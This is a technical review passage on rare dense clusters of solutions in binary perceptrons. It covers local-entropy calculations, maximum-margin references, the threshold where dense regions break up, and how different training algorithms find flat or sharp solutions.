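In the plain teacher-student version, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) found in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* that the teacher's weights are as isolated as any typical solution, so using them as the reference doesn't find the dense regions. But they had reason to keep looking, because the solutions returned by fast learning algorithms had exponentially many neighbours at distances where typical solutions have none.

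### Reweighting solutions by their local entropy

Their method gives each solution a weight that grows with its number of neighbours. If C(w̃, d) is the number of solutions at distance d from w̃, the weight is C(w̃, d)^y, and the number y sets how strongly the calculation favours crowded surroundings. The resulting quantity is

F(d, y) = −(1/(Ny)) ⟨ ln Σ C(w̃, d)^y ⟩,

where the sum runs over all solutions w̃ and the angle brackets again denote the average over training sets. Physicists call this a large-deviation measure, because it describes exponentially rare cases.

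As y approaches zero, all solutions count equally and the local entropy reduces to the Franz-Parisi value. At y = 1, the calculation counts pairs of solutions. Larger values of y can reveal solutions that both calculations miss. Suppose that e^(0.3N) ordinary solutions each have e^(0.01N) others at a given distance, while e^(0.1N) rare solutions each have e^(0.05N). The ordinary group has total weight e^((0.3 + 0.01y)N) and the rare group e^((0.1 + 0.05y)N), so the rare group dominates only when y exceeds 5.

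The same formula gives two entropies. The derivative of −yF with respect to y is the local entropy of the selected references. Subtracting y times this local entropy from −yF leaves the external entropy, which measures how many such references there are. In the example with y = 6, the local entropy is 0.05 and the external entropy is 0.1. (The main text of the 2015 paper omits a minus sign from its formula for the local entropy, but the supplement has it right.)

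For random labels, Baldassi and colleagues found references with positive local entropy at all short distances, for every constraint density below capacity. Very close to these references, the local entropy almost equals its upper bound h(d).

The calculation is laborious because the choice of reference now depends on its neighbours. One can no longer solve the references' equations separately and must instead solve nine equations together for random labels, or 13 with a teacher.

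One also has to find y. If y is too large, the external entropy becomes negative, which is impossible for a count of references. For every constraint density and distance, Baldassi and colleagues therefore searched numerically for the y at which the external entropy reaches zero. The densest surroundings correspond to infinite y, where the assumption of replica symmetry fails, so they regarded their local entropies as probable lower bounds. Dropping this assumption would have added more unknowns and nested integrals than they could handle.

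The calculation selects the best references separately at each distance, so the points on one curve can describe different reference solutions. A curve computed for any single solution can therefore lie below this curve.

The method also applies beyond binary perceptrons. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* applied it to weights with several discrete levels and again found rare dense regions among a majority of isolated solutions. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, applied it to the stable states of a random recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other. Dense clusters of stable states appeared once each unit's connection to itself exceeded a critical strength.

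### Drawing solutions with a larger margin

In 2021, Baldassi and colleagues found a simpler way to reach the dense regions. They used the ordinary Franz-Parisi calculation with κ = 0 and gave the references a margin κ̃ above zero, which adds no unknowns and requires no search for y. In 2022, Baldassi and colleagues chose this method for the random-features model because the large-deviation formalism had become too cumbersome.

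A solution with margin κ̃ is guaranteed to have other solutions near it. With inputs of +1 or −1, flipping one weight lowers a pattern's stability by at most 2/√N, so flipping fewer than κ̃√N/2 weights leaves every pattern correctly classified. For a million weights and a margin of 0.418, that is about 200 flips. But this number is a smaller fraction of the weights in larger networks, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that the solution lies in a dense region.

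The table applies the earlier estimate of the local entropy, h(d) + α ln(1 − δE(d)), at larger distances. It uses α = 0.5 and assumes that the stabilities follow a Gaussian restricted to values above κ̃. All entropies are multiplied by 1,000.

| Distance d | Upper bound | κ̃ = 0 | κ̃ = 0.01 | κ̃ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.13 | −0.88 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | −2.17 | −0.57 | 1.02 |
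| 0.001 | 7.91 | −2.26 | −0.42 | 7.24 |
| 0.01 | 56.0 | 23.1 | 24.9 | 38.5 |

With a margin of 0.01, the estimate is positive at the shortest distance, negative at the next two and positive again at the last. Flipping a fraction d of the weights at random shifts the stabilities by about 2√d. When this shift is much smaller than the margin, almost no patterns fail. Once it reaches the margin, many patterns near the threshold fail together, and there are still too few possible flips to compensate. At longer distances there are enough possible flips for solutions to reappear. With a margin of 0.1, the failures start only at distances where there are enough possible flips to outweigh them, so the estimate never becomes negative.

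### From isolated points to dense regions

The full replica calculation gives the same sequence of shapes, although the changes happen at somewhat larger margins than in this estimate. For random labels at α = 0.5, Baldassi and colleagues found four cases in 2021:

| Margin κ̃ of the reference | Curve as the distance grows from zero | Surroundings of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls below zero, then rises | No solutions nearby |
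| Between 0 and about 0.03 | Rises, falls below zero, then rises again | A small dense ball inside an empty shell |
| About 0.03 to 0.04 | Rises, dips but stays positive, then rises again | A small dense ball, with fewer solutions just outside it |
| About 0.04 to 0.418 | Rises steadily | A dense region with no characteristic size |

"Monotonic" here means that the curve rises all the way to its main maximum, at the typical distance between the reference and all other solutions.

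In the second and third cases, the curve has another maximum at a short distance, which marks the size of the ball. The ball is surrounded by either an empty shell or a dip. An empty shell contains no solutions, so one can cross it only by changing a positive fraction of the weights at once. A dip still contains exponentially many solutions, but fewer than the ball, even though there are far more weight settings at that distance. A search that wanders at random among solutions would therefore tend to stay in the ball. Baldassi and colleagues call such balls "entropically" isolated.

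Neither obstacle remains above a margin of about 0.04. The local entropy then increases with the margin at every distance up to 0.285, so over those distances the curve for the largest possible margin, κ_max ≈ 0.418, is the highest. This holds for about nine-tenths of the possible range of margins, but only a tiny share of solutions have margins above 0.04. If the stabilities of 500 patterns were independent and half-Gaussian, the chance that all exceeded 0.04 would be about 1 in 10 million.

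The random-features model behaves similarly. Baldassi and colleagues calculated its curves in 2022 at α = 0.5 and α_T = 8 (for example, 1,000 inputs, 8,000 patterns and 16,000 weights). Very small margins can still produce empty shells or dips. With larger margins the curve becomes monotonic, and it is again highest at κ_max, which is about 0.847, twice its value for random labels.

In both models, the dense regions therefore exist at the same constraint density α as the isolated solutions that form the majority. As α rises, the maximum margin κ_max shrinks, and eventually even the curve for κ_max develops a dip.

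### What a dense region looks like

High-margin solutions are extremely rare. At α = 0.5 with random labels, the entropy is about 0.31 for all solutions but zero for those with the maximum margin, κ_max. In a network of 1,000 weights, a solution drawn uniformly at random would have the maximum margin with a probability of roughly 1 in 10^135.

High-margin solutions are also closer together than other solutions, and so are concentrated in a small part of weight space. Solving the replica equations at this constraint density shows that two typical zero-margin solutions differ in about 34 per cent of their weights. A maximum-margin solution differs from a typical zero-margin one in 28.5 per cent, and two maximum-margin solutions differ in even fewer.

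Despite this, high-margin solutions are isolated from one another, in agreement with Gong and Li's theorem. The solutions immediately around them have smaller margins, because flipping a few weights pushes some patterns below the required margin but leaves them far from the threshold at zero.

In the earlier example of a million weights and half a million patterns, flipping 1,000 random weights almost never causes an error if every stability is at least 0.418. Almost all the weight settings 1,000 flips away are therefore solutions, but almost none of them has a margin of 0.418.

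Baldassi and colleagues put the point more strongly in 2021, writing that almost all configurations are solutions up to a small distance proportional to N. This can't be exactly true in the limit of large N. At a fixed d, each pattern has some small chance of failing, so with enough patterns at least one almost certainly fails. The fraction of configurations that are solutions then shrinks exponentially with N, but at short distances it shrinks so slowly that the local entropy is almost indistinguishable from the upper bound.

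Baldassi and colleagues describe a dense region as a union of such neighbourhoods. High-margin solutions sit in the middle, isolated from each other, and solutions of smaller and smaller margin fill the space around and between them. The local entropy supports most of this picture, but it only counts solutions at a given distance, so it does not show whether small steps can lead from one solution to another without leaving the set of solutions.

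### Are maximum-margin solutions the flattest?

The margin depends only on the smallest stability, while local entropy depends on all of them. A solution with a few stabilities slightly below κ_max and many far above it could have more neighbours than a typical maximum-margin solution. The margin-based method could therefore miss the flattest solutions.

To check this, Baldassi and colleagues used focusing Belief Propagation, an algorithm designed to find the densest regions. They ran it with 2,001 weights on 10 training sets of 1,000 random patterns each. They measured the local entropy around each solution with ordinary Belief Propagation, at 50 strengths of bias towards that solution. The average curve was only slightly above the theoretical curve for κ_max.

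Maximum-margin solutions are therefore close to the flattest, but not identical to them. The experiment is firmer evidence that flatter solutions exist than that maximum-margin solutions are close to the flattest. A higher curve shows that flatter solutions exist, subject to the accuracy of Belief Propagation and the small size of the networks, but the algorithm may have missed solutions that are flatter still. The large-deviation calculation is a useful second check because it does not depend on what any algorithm finds. Its curves stop being monotonic at a constraint density only slightly higher than the one obtained from maximum-margin references.

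### A more rigorous calculation for the symmetric perceptron

The curves above all rely on the replica method. Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, found that most of the calculation can be proved for the symmetric perceptron, where a smaller κ is a stricter requirement. They drew references uniformly from solutions that satisfy a tighter bound κ₀ and counted the solutions around them that satisfy κ.

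When the constraint density is small, the local entropy is close to

φ(d) = h(d) + α E[ ln Prob( |(1 − 2d)Z₀ + 2√(d(1 − d)) Z| ≤ κ ) ],

or to zero where this expression is negative. Here Z₀ is the reference's weighted sum for one pattern, a Gaussian variable restricted to the range from −κ₀ to κ₀. The variable Z is an independent standard Gaussian that represents the effect of the flips. The probability is over Z, and the average E is over Z₀. The formula is the counterpart of the small-α expansion for the ordinary perceptron.

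Like the proofs of isolation for this model, the proof starts from planted training sets. It compares the average of the squared number of neighbours with the square of the average number. If the two were close, the number of neighbours would rarely be far from its average. At any fixed α the average of the square is exponentially larger, but the exponential rate goes to zero as α does, so the formula becomes exact in that limit. The proof also assumes that the logarithm of the number of neighbours is rarely far from its average. Mathematicians have proved weaker versions of this assumption for the symmetric perceptron, but not the version required here.

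Barbier and colleagues then solved the formula numerically for references with the tightest bound that any solution can satisfy. They found two thresholds:

- Below κ ≈ 1.429 √(α/ln(1/α)), the curve has a dip, which they call an entropic barrier.
- Below κ ≈ 1.239 √(α/ln(1/α)), there is an empty shell, which they call an energetic barrier.

At α = 0.01, these formulas give about 0.067 and 0.058. Solutions exist for bounds κ as small as about 10^−30, so even these references have an empty shell around them for nearly all orders of magnitude of κ at which solutions exist. As κ increases, references with the tightest bound lose the shell and the dip before other references do. This supports using maximum-margin references in the ordinary perceptron, although the proof does not cover that model.

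The local entropy cannot determine whether solutions are connected. Barbier and colleagues also describe a proof by Abbe, Li and Sly that, in the symmetric perceptron, typical solutions with a tighter bound belong to connected sets of solutions with the looser bound, and that these sets extend over a positive fraction of the weights. At least in this model, then, the isolated high-margin solutions have paths leading far away from them.

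The implications of the barriers for algorithms are less clear. Gamarnik and colleagues had earlier ruled out a wide class of efficient algorithms when κ is below some constant times √(α/ln(1/α)), the same scaling as the two thresholds. But the best algorithm proven to succeed needs κ to be at least a constant times √α, which is larger by a factor that grows as α falls. Barbier and colleagues left open whether efficient algorithms work between these two bounds, where the local entropy is already monotonic.

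Barbier and colleagues also explained why the standard replica calculation had missed the rare clusters. In 2015, Baldassi and colleagues had found no sign of dense regions in the usual equations for one-step replica symmetry breaking, and concluded that it was essential to fix the distance from a reference. Barbier and colleagues found that, in the symmetric perceptron, the usual equations do describe the clusters, but only when the group size m is much larger than one. Researchers had not looked there because m lies between zero and one when the equations describe typical solutions. Some of the relevant solutions to the equations also lie on a branch that physicists had dismissed as unphysical.

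### Local entropy without replicas

Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, recalculated the local entropy for the ordinary perceptron using random duality theory. This method replaces a hard random optimisation problem with a simpler one that has the same typical value. It approaches the answer through increasingly detailed approximations, called levels of lifting, and Stojnic used the second level.

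The calculation looks for the weight setting with the most solutions at a given distance, whether or not that setting is itself a solution. This makes a negative result stronger, because if no point in weight space has exponentially many solutions at that distance, then no solution does either.

Stojnic found a maximum local entropy of 0.0049 for α = 0.77 and 0.0015 for α = 0.78 at a distance of 0.005, where the upper bound is about 0.031. At α = 0.78, the calculation broke down for distances below about 0.0035, where it no longer found exponentially many solutions around any point, except possibly at extremely small distances. It did not break down at α = 0.77. An earlier replica calculation of the same quantity had also placed the change between these two densities.

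The agreement is reassuring, but the two calculations are less independent than they appear. Stojnic notes that their formulas become identical when certain parameters of the replica calculation are close to zero. The recalculation therefore derives the replica formula a second way, using the general theorems of random duality theory and numerical solutions of the resulting equations. This doesn't test whether a more detailed approximation would move the breakdown, though Stojnic expects only tiny changes at higher levels.

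## Locating the point where dense regions appear as parameters are added

With random labels, dense regions exist at α = 0.5 patterns per weight but seem to have broken up by α = 0.78. They break up at the local-entropy transition, α_LE, above which even the curve around maximum-margin references has a dip. For a fixed training set, α falls as the network gains weights, so α_LE also determines how many weights the network needs before dense regions appear.

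### Following the maximum-margin curve

At α = 0.5 with random labels, references with margins between about 0.04 and 0.418 have monotonic curves. The lower end of this range is κ̃_u, the margin above which the curve is monotonic, and the upper end is κ_max. As α rises, κ_max shrinks and κ̃_u grows, until the range closes at

κ̃_u(α_LE) = κ_max(α_LE).

For random labels, the two meet at a margin of about 0.10. Beyond that point, no solution has a margin large enough for a monotonic curve.

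It is not necessary to calculate κ̃_u separately for each α. Baldassi and colleagues followed only the curve for κ_max in 2021:

1. Choose α and find κ_max from the entropy formula.
2. Calculate the Franz-Parisi curve for references with margin κ_max, counting all solutions with zero margin or more.
3. Take the derivative of the curve with respect to d. If the curve is monotonic, the derivative is positive at every distance up to the main maximum.
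4. Repeat at higher values of α until the derivative touches zero at a short distance. This α is α_LE.

Just above α_LE, the derivative crosses zero twice at short distances, once at a small local maximum and once at the bottom of a dip. The transition is easier to see in the derivative than in the curve itself, which is almost flat there. For random labels, the curve was still monotonic at α = 0.727 and stopped being monotonic at about 0.729. At higher α, the dip deepens into an empty shell.

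### Fitting the data comes before dense regions

In 2022, Baldassi and colleagues applied the same procedure to the random-features model. With two patterns per teacher weight (α_T = 2), the curve was monotonic at α = 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and the new zero appeared at about 0.906. Solutions exist up to α_c ≈ 1.045. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 patterns, the student can therefore fit the data once it has about 1,914 weights, but dense regions appear only at about 2,208 weights, 15 per cent more.

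| | α_c | Weights per pattern needed to fit the data | α_LE | Weights per pattern needed for dense regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels (α_T → 0) | 0.833 | 1.20 | 0.729 | 1.37 |
| α_T = 2 | 1.045 | 0.96 | 0.906 | 1.10 |

Calculating both thresholds for many values of α_T gives a phase diagram, with α_T on the horizontal axis and α on the vertical axis. A network that gains weights moves straight down this diagram through three regions:

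- **Above α_c**, no setting of the weights fits the training set.
- **Between α_LE and α_c**, solutions exist, but they are isolated or lie in dense balls of limited size.
- **Below α_LE**, some solutions lie in dense regions that extend over large distances.

Both thresholds are higher at α_T = 2 than for random labels, so a network needs fewer weights per pattern when the labels follow a rule. The relative gap between the thresholds is similar in both cases, with one requiring 14 per cent more weights than the other for random labels and 15 per cent more at α_T = 2.

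According to Baldassi and colleagues, adding weights creates new solutions that connect the existing ones, and adding more enlarges the connected region. Most solutions remain isolated throughout, so α_LE marks a change in a tiny minority of solutions. An entropy calculation for typical solutions shows nothing unusual at α_LE.

### Why convex models have only one threshold

In a convex model, such as the spherical perceptron with zero or positive margin, the solutions form one connected region. Adding patterns shrinks this region continuously to a single point at capacity, so the connected region lasts as long as solutions exist.

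In the binary model, the dense regions also shrink as α rises, but they break into pieces before the solutions run out. If one adds weights instead, the large dense regions appear at α_LE, when the network can already fit its data. Baldassi and colleagues describe their sudden appearance as a discontinuous transition.

### How reliable is the estimate?

Several methods give estimates of the same transition for random labels:

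| Method or quantity | Constraint density α | Weights for 1,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (solutions exist) | 0.833 | 1,200 |
| Local entropy, random duality theory | 0.77 to 0.78 | 1,280 to 1,300 |
| Capacity formula with one condition removed | 0.776 | 1,290 |
| Local entropy, large-deviation measure | 0.77 | 1,300 |
| Best known algorithms | 0.75 to 0.77 | 1,300 to 1,330 |
| Local entropy, maximum-margin references | 0.729 | 1,370 |

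The estimate from maximum-margin references is probably too low, because these are not quite the flattest solutions. A dense region could remain around a flatter solution after the curve for typical maximum-margin references has developed a dip. The large-deviation measure uses the references with the most neighbours, so it gives a higher estimate of the transition. Baldassi and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two estimates to this choice of references, and add that the assumption of replica symmetry may play a minor role.

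The performance of algorithms also suggests a higher value. Stojnic reports that fast algorithms solve the problem up to about α = 0.75 and sometimes 0.77. The maximum-margin estimate of 0.729 therefore cannot be a strict upper limit for algorithms, although Baldassi and colleagues proposed it as an easier way to estimate one.

The same error probably affects the random-features model. If the estimate for that model is too low by the same proportion, the transition at α_T = 2 would be near 0.96, and dense regions would appear with about 9 per cent more weights than are needed to fit the data, rather than 15 per cent. Baldassi and colleagues expected the error to be too small for their simulations to detect.

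The large-deviation value also has a weakness, because the replica-symmetric version of the calculation has no consistent solution above 0.77, as Zecchina and Perrupato note. They relate this failure to the point where the local entropy stops being monotonic, but the calculation cannot describe what replaces the dense region beyond that point. For the plain teacher-student perceptron, they put the transition at about 1.1 patterns per weight, below the 1.25 at which the teacher becomes the only solution.

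### An estimate without local entropy

Stojnic (2025), in *Binary perceptron computational gap*, obtained a similar number by applying random duality theory to the capacity, without calculating local entropy. Each level of lifting adds parameters, including a sequence of numbers c that normally has to decrease. Under this condition, the second level gives the known capacity of 0.833 and higher levels leave it unchanged.

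Stojnic removed the condition and continued:

| Level | Estimate of α |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2732 |
| 2 | 0.8331 |
| 3 | 0.7843 |
| 4 | 0.7777 |
| 5 | 0.7764 |

The last two steps lower the estimate by 0.0066 and 0.0013, and Stojnic expects it to settle between 0.775 and 0.776. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) defines the statistical-computational gap as the capacity minus the highest constraint density that efficient algorithms can reach. By this definition, a limit of 0.776 would mean a gap of about 0.057.

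The values from the third level on are no longer estimates of the capacity, and no theorem connects them to algorithms. Stojnic's argument for a connection rests partly on an analogy with spin glasses. In a model where every interaction involves three spins, removing a similar ordering condition gives an energy very close to what a leading algorithm reaches. Stojnic also points to a version of the Hopfield model, a network that stores memories, in which algorithms come close to the values calculated without the condition.

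At the third level, Stojnic's equations have the same form as one-step replica symmetry breaking with groups of size m = 4.33, although the condition on c would normally keep m below one. Barbier and colleagues had found the rare clusters of the symmetric perceptron at values of m well above one, so Stojnic's calculation may be detecting the same kind of cluster in the ordinary perceptron.

*Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) applies the same method to the symmetric perceptron. With κ = 1, where the capacity is about 1.82, it puts the threshold at 1.59 to 1.60, again close to the prediction from local entropy. But the paper says it "remains a mystery at present" whether local entropy is related to algorithmic thresholds.

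### Does a monotonic curve mean that solutions are connected?

Local entropy only counts solutions, so a monotonic curve does not settle this. In a network of 1,000 weights, one can choose at least 30 billion weight settings that each differ from a reference in 10 weights and from one another in at least 10. If these were the only solutions at that distance, the local entropy would be about 0.024, a little under half the maximum, even though flipping a single weight would never turn one of them into another.

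Barbier (2024), in *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, showed that this is a real problem for the symmetric model. The calculation starts with a planted solution whose weighted sums follow any chosen distribution P between −κ and κ. At short distances, its local entropy is approximately

d ln(1/d) − 0.95α√d × [P(κ) + P(−κ)].

The negative term dominates at short enough distances unless P is zero at both limits. Therefore, any planted solution with some weighted sums right up to the limit is isolated from other solutions that satisfy the same limit, even if the planted solution is unusual in other ways.

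References with a tighter bound avoid this because their weighted sums stay away from κ, but the solutions counted around them only have to satisfy the looser bound. *Finding the right path* argues that these neighbours are themselves isolated, so favouring references with high local entropy is not enough to find solutions that an algorithm can reach.

Barbier therefore studied chains of solutions:

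1. Plant a solution, usually with a tighter bound than the others.
2. Draw the next solution from those at a short, fixed distance from the current one.
3. Calculate how many choices remain for the following step. If the number is exponential in N, continue.
4. Check whether the overlap with the starting point eventually falls to zero. If it does, the chain has escaped.

The full calculation requires the overlap between every pair of solutions in the chain. To simplify it, Barbier first assumed that the chain has no memory, so each solution depends directly on only the one before it.

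At α = 0.5, such a chain can escape by single flips only if κ is above roughly √(0.91 ln N). This threshold is about 2.5 for 1,000 weights and 3.5 for a million, although solutions exist for any κ above about 0.32. At κ = 3.5, the problem is almost trivial, because a random setting of the weights satisfies more than 99.9 per cent of the patterns. The threshold grows with N, so at any fixed κ, chains without memory stay near their starting point if the network is large enough.

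Monte Carlo simulations agreed with this prediction as long as the number of attempted flips was proportional to N. In longer runs below the threshold, Barbier found chains that escaped, but their steps depended on earlier parts of the chain. A calculation with hierarchical memory confirmed that escaping chains exist over a wider range of α and κ. Connected solutions therefore exist, but ordinary sampling around a reference misrepresents them.

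*Finding the right path* builds connectivity into the choice of the reference. The calculation gives more weight to references that have many neighbours, to neighbours that have many neighbours of their own, and so on for a chosen number of steps. This calculation finds a cluster of connected solutions that extends far from any starting point. As κ decreases, the paths through this cluster become unstable at a value of κ that depends on α. A Monte Carlo search designed to follow such paths found solutions down to about the same value.

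The Franz-Parisi criterion understated the isolated range in this model. If the same happens in the ordinary perceptron, the connected regions could disappear at a lower α than the local entropy suggests. Using maximum-margin references causes an error in the opposite direction. The threshold is unlikely to be much lower, provided that the algorithms that reach 0.75 do end up in connected regions.

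### A conjectured limit for efficient algorithms

Interpreting α_LE as a limit for algorithms relies on two conjectures, which Zecchina and Perrupato state explicitly. One is that the densest clusters are all connected below the transition and break into separate pieces above it. The other is that this break creates an overlap gap, a range of distances at which no pairs of the relevant solutions exist, and that even sophisticated algorithms fail because of this gap.

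The evidence for this is mainly numerical. The local-entropy estimates of 0.77 to 0.78 lie just above the densities that the best algorithms reach. In the random-features model, Baldassi and colleagues likewise found no algorithm that succeeded above α_LE. A better algorithm could still succeed above these values.

An overlap gap does not always make a problem hard. Stojnic cites a shortest-path problem that efficient algorithms solve despite such a gap. Gaps do rule out some classes of algorithms, especially those whose output changes little when the data change slightly.

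Connected clusters also exist on both sides of α_LE. According to Stojnic, the large connected sets that Abbe, Li and Sly found in the symmetric perceptron exist at every constraint density below capacity, and the result extends to the ordinary perceptron under some technical assumptions. So if α_LE is a limit for algorithms, it must be because the clusters change in size or accessibility there.

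A proof that no efficient algorithm succeeds above α_LE would also prove that P is not equal to NP, because proposed solutions are quick to check. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, so mathematicians prove limits for particular kinds of algorithms instead. For example, Li and Schoenbach proved that online algorithms, which fix the weights one after another without revising them, cannot find isolated solutions. This helps explain why successful online algorithms find atypical solutions, but it does not prove that α_LE is their limit. Above α_LE, solutions with a positive margin still have exponentially many neighbours at short distances, so they are not isolated in the theorem's sense.

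## Comparing the solutions that training algorithms find

If efficient algorithms succeed because dense regions exist, they should return flat solutions and fail once those regions break up. An algorithm that samples solutions uniformly should return sharp ones, and should find them only in small networks. Baldassi and colleagues tested both predictions in 2022 on the random-features model, using algorithms that ranged from near-uniform sampling to an explicit search for dense regions.

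### How the algorithms search

Zero-temperature Monte Carlo proposes flipping one weight at a time and rejects any flip that adds errors. Simulated annealing also proposes single flips, but accepts a flip that adds k errors with probability e^(−βk) and gradually raises β. Baldassi and colleagues started at β = 1 and added 0.005 after each sweep of N attempted flips. Their search therefore accepts a flip that adds one error 37 per cent of the time at the start, but less than once in a billion attempts after 4,000 sweeps. Given enough time to equilibrate, either search would be equally likely to reach any solution, so it would almost always return a typical one.

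Belief Propagation can count solutions, and it can also produce one by setting each weight to the value it takes in most solutions. The result is roughly the average of all solutions, rounded to binary weights. Averaging cancels the parts on which the solutions disagree, so after rescaling, the average lies further from the threshold than the solutions do. With random labels at α = 0.05, a rough expansion of the replica formulas gives the rounded average a mean stability of about 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. In a typical solution, about 8 per cent of the patterns have stabilities below 0.1.

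Focusing Belief Propagation models y copies of the network that attract one another and must all be solutions. The copies can be arranged in many more ways where many solutions lie close together, so the algorithm favours dense regions, much as the large-deviation calculation does by weighting each reference by C^y. All the copies have the same statistics, so the algorithm needs to store only one set of estimates. Baldassi and colleagues used 10 copies and strengthened the attraction in 30 steps, until the estimates settled on a single weight setting.

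SBPI (stochastic BP-inspired) is a faster approximation. It keeps a hidden integer for each weight, whose sign is the weight. It goes through the patterns one at a time. If it gets a pattern wrong, it moves every hidden integer in the direction that helps that pattern. If the pattern is correct but its stability is below a threshold, it sometimes strengthens the weights that already favour the right answer, which makes them harder to reverse. Baldassi and colleagues set this threshold at 2 and the probability of strengthening at 0.3.

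BinaryNet adapts gradient descent to binary weights. It keeps a real-valued copy of each weight but uses only the signs to compute the network's output. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which favours large stabilities even among solutions. It treats the sign function as smooth to obtain a gradient, then applies the updates to the real-valued copies.

| Algorithm | Solutions it tends to find | Limit on each run |
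|---|---|---|
| Zero-temperature Monte Carlo | Typical, if it equilibrates | 200 sweeps |
| Simulated annealing | Typical, if it equilibrates | 4,000 sweeps |
| Belief Propagation | Near the average of typical solutions | 200 updates |
| Focusing Belief Propagation | In the densest regions | 30 steps of increasing attraction |
| SBPI | In dense regions | 500 iterations |
| BinaryNet | With large stabilities | 2,000 epochs |

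### Success as the network gains weights

For the main test, Baldassi and colleagues used 201 inputs and three patterns per teacher weight (α_T = 3), for a total of 603 patterns. They kept these fixed and varied the number of student weights. They ran simulated annealing and SBPI five times on each of 20 training sets, and focusing Belief Propagation three times on each of 10.

Baldassi and colleagues plot results for three of the algorithms, none of which found a solution above α_LE, even below the interpolation threshold, where solutions exist according to the theory. They report the same failure for BinaryNet but do not plot it.

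This result is consistent with α_LE being a limit for algorithms, but it does not locate the limit precisely. The networks near the transition had only several hundred weights, and transitions are blurred at that size. Runs that failed within 500 iterations might also have succeeded if they had continued.

### Simulated annealing in larger networks

Simulated annealing did find solutions when the network had many more weights than patterns. To check whether this was because the network was small, Baldassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51, 101, 201 and 401 inputs, again with three patterns per teacher weight. They used 40 training sets for each of the two smaller sizes and 20 for each of the two larger ones, with two runs per set.

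At a given constraint density, solutions became harder to find as the number of inputs rose, though models of each size could still reach zero or very low training error with enough additional weights. This may be because a smaller share of the single flips around a typical solution cause no errors when there are more inputs. In the earlier estimate for random labels at α = 0.05, that share falls from about 17 per cent with 51 inputs to 0.7 per cent with 401.

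When simulated annealing succeeded, its solutions had the test error that the replica theory predicts for typical solutions. Zero-temperature Monte Carlo solutions also had this test error, in addition to the match in stabilities described earlier. Both searches stop at the first solution they reach, so they aren't guaranteed to sample uniformly, but these checks suggest that they sample almost uniformly.

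Baldassi and colleagues also ran zero-temperature Monte Carlo with a required margin, using 603 patterns, 10 training sets and two restarts for each. With larger margins, the search needed more weights per pattern to find a solution. This fits the theory, in which high-margin solutions are rare and isolated.

### Local energy of the solutions

Baldassi and colleagues measured the local energy of solutions found by zero-temperature Monte Carlo, SBPI and Belief Propagation. They used five patterns per teacher weight (α_T = 5) and several constraint densities.

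The solutions from SBPI and Belief Propagation became flatter as the network gained weights, but the Monte Carlo solutions stayed sharp at every level of overparameterisation, including the smallest α. The effect of adding weights on flatness therefore depends on the training algorithm.

The theory predicts both results. Typical solutions remain sharp however many weights one adds, but more weights also allow larger margins, and an algorithm that avoids small stabilities can take advantage of this.

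The curves are direct evidence that the algorithms find different kinds of solutions, but local energy alone cannot show that the Monte Carlo solutions are isolated. The evidence that efficient algorithms reach dense regions is more direct for random labels, because in 2021 Baldassi and colleagues counted the solutions around those found by focusing Belief Propagation.

### What a fair comparison requires

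Local energy depends on the constraint density α as well as the algorithm, so a fair comparison uses the same α for every algorithm. It also uses the same network size, because a search that finds typical solutions in a network of 1,000 weights may find none in a network of 100,000.

The stopping rule also affects the comparison. Monte Carlo stops at its first solution, whereas a gradient method can continue to increase the stabilities after it has removed every error. If one algorithm stops at its first solution and another trains for 2,000 epochs, the second may find flatter solutions only because it trained for longer. Measuring every algorithm at its first solution, and again after a fixed amount of further training, can separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of training time.

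A comparison should also give the algorithms similar amounts of computation. A Monte Carlo sweep, a pass of SBPI through the training set and an epoch of BinaryNet each take a number of operations roughly proportional to N × P. By this measure, simulated annealing had up to eight times as much computation as SBPI in the experiments above, while zero-temperature Monte Carlo had less than half as much. Simulated annealing is therefore unlikely to have difficulty in larger networks because it had less computation than SBPI, but this is less clear for zero-temperature Monte Carlo.

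A comparison needs repeated runs with both new training sets and new random seeds. Five runs on one training set show how much the result depends on chance in the search, but they are weak evidence about other training sets. The 100 runs of simulated annealing in the main test, at five per training set, cover only 20 independent training sets.

A comparison should also report failed runs, because the average training error doesn't show how many runs failed. With 603 patterns, an average error of 0.17 per cent could mean that every run failed with one error, or that nine runs in ten found a solution and the tenth ended with ten errors. The success plot of Baldassi and colleagues shows average errors, so it doesn't give the fraction of successful runs. Failures can also bias measurements of flatness. If an algorithm solves only the easiest tenth of the training sets, its solutions may look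 flat because those training sets allow larger margins.

The caption for the local-energy experiment gives neither the network size nor the number of runs, and only SBPI appears in both the success plot and the local-energy plot. The difference between Monte Carlo and the other algorithms is more convincing than a finer ranking of SBPI and Belief Propagation would be, because it agrees with an independent calculation.

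### Algorithms that provably succeed

Mathematicians have proved that some efficient algorithms find solutions of the plain binary perceptron with random labels, and Gong and colleagues describe two. Kim and Roche's 1998 algorithm sets the weights in several stages by majority votes among the patterns and succeeds below α = 0.005. In 2025, Li, Schramm and Zhou reached α = 0.1 with methods from discrepancy theory, which studies how to choose signs so that many sums stay small at once.

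Jo and Lee raised the proven density to 0.327 in 2026, as Li and Schoenbach report. Their online algorithm processes one input position at a time, reads that position's value in every pattern, and permanently fixes the corresponding weight. Jo and Lee also determined the exact limit for online algorithms, which lies between 0.327 and 0.367.

| Algorithm | Constraint density | Weights for 1,000 patterns |
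|---|---|---|
| Kim and Roche (proved) | 0.005 | 200,000 |
| Li, Schramm and Zhou (proved) | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Jo and Lee (proved) | 0.327 | 3,060 |
| Best heuristic algorithms (simulations) | about 0.75 | 1,330 |

Li and Schoenbach report that Huang, Sellke and Sun constructed a message-passing algorithm in 2026 that is optimal among Lipschitz algorithms, whose outputs change at most in proportion to changes in the data. Li and Schoenbach expect it to work at higher densities than Jo and Lee's algorithm, which would further narrow the gap between proof and practice, but confirming this requires solving an optimisation problem numerically.

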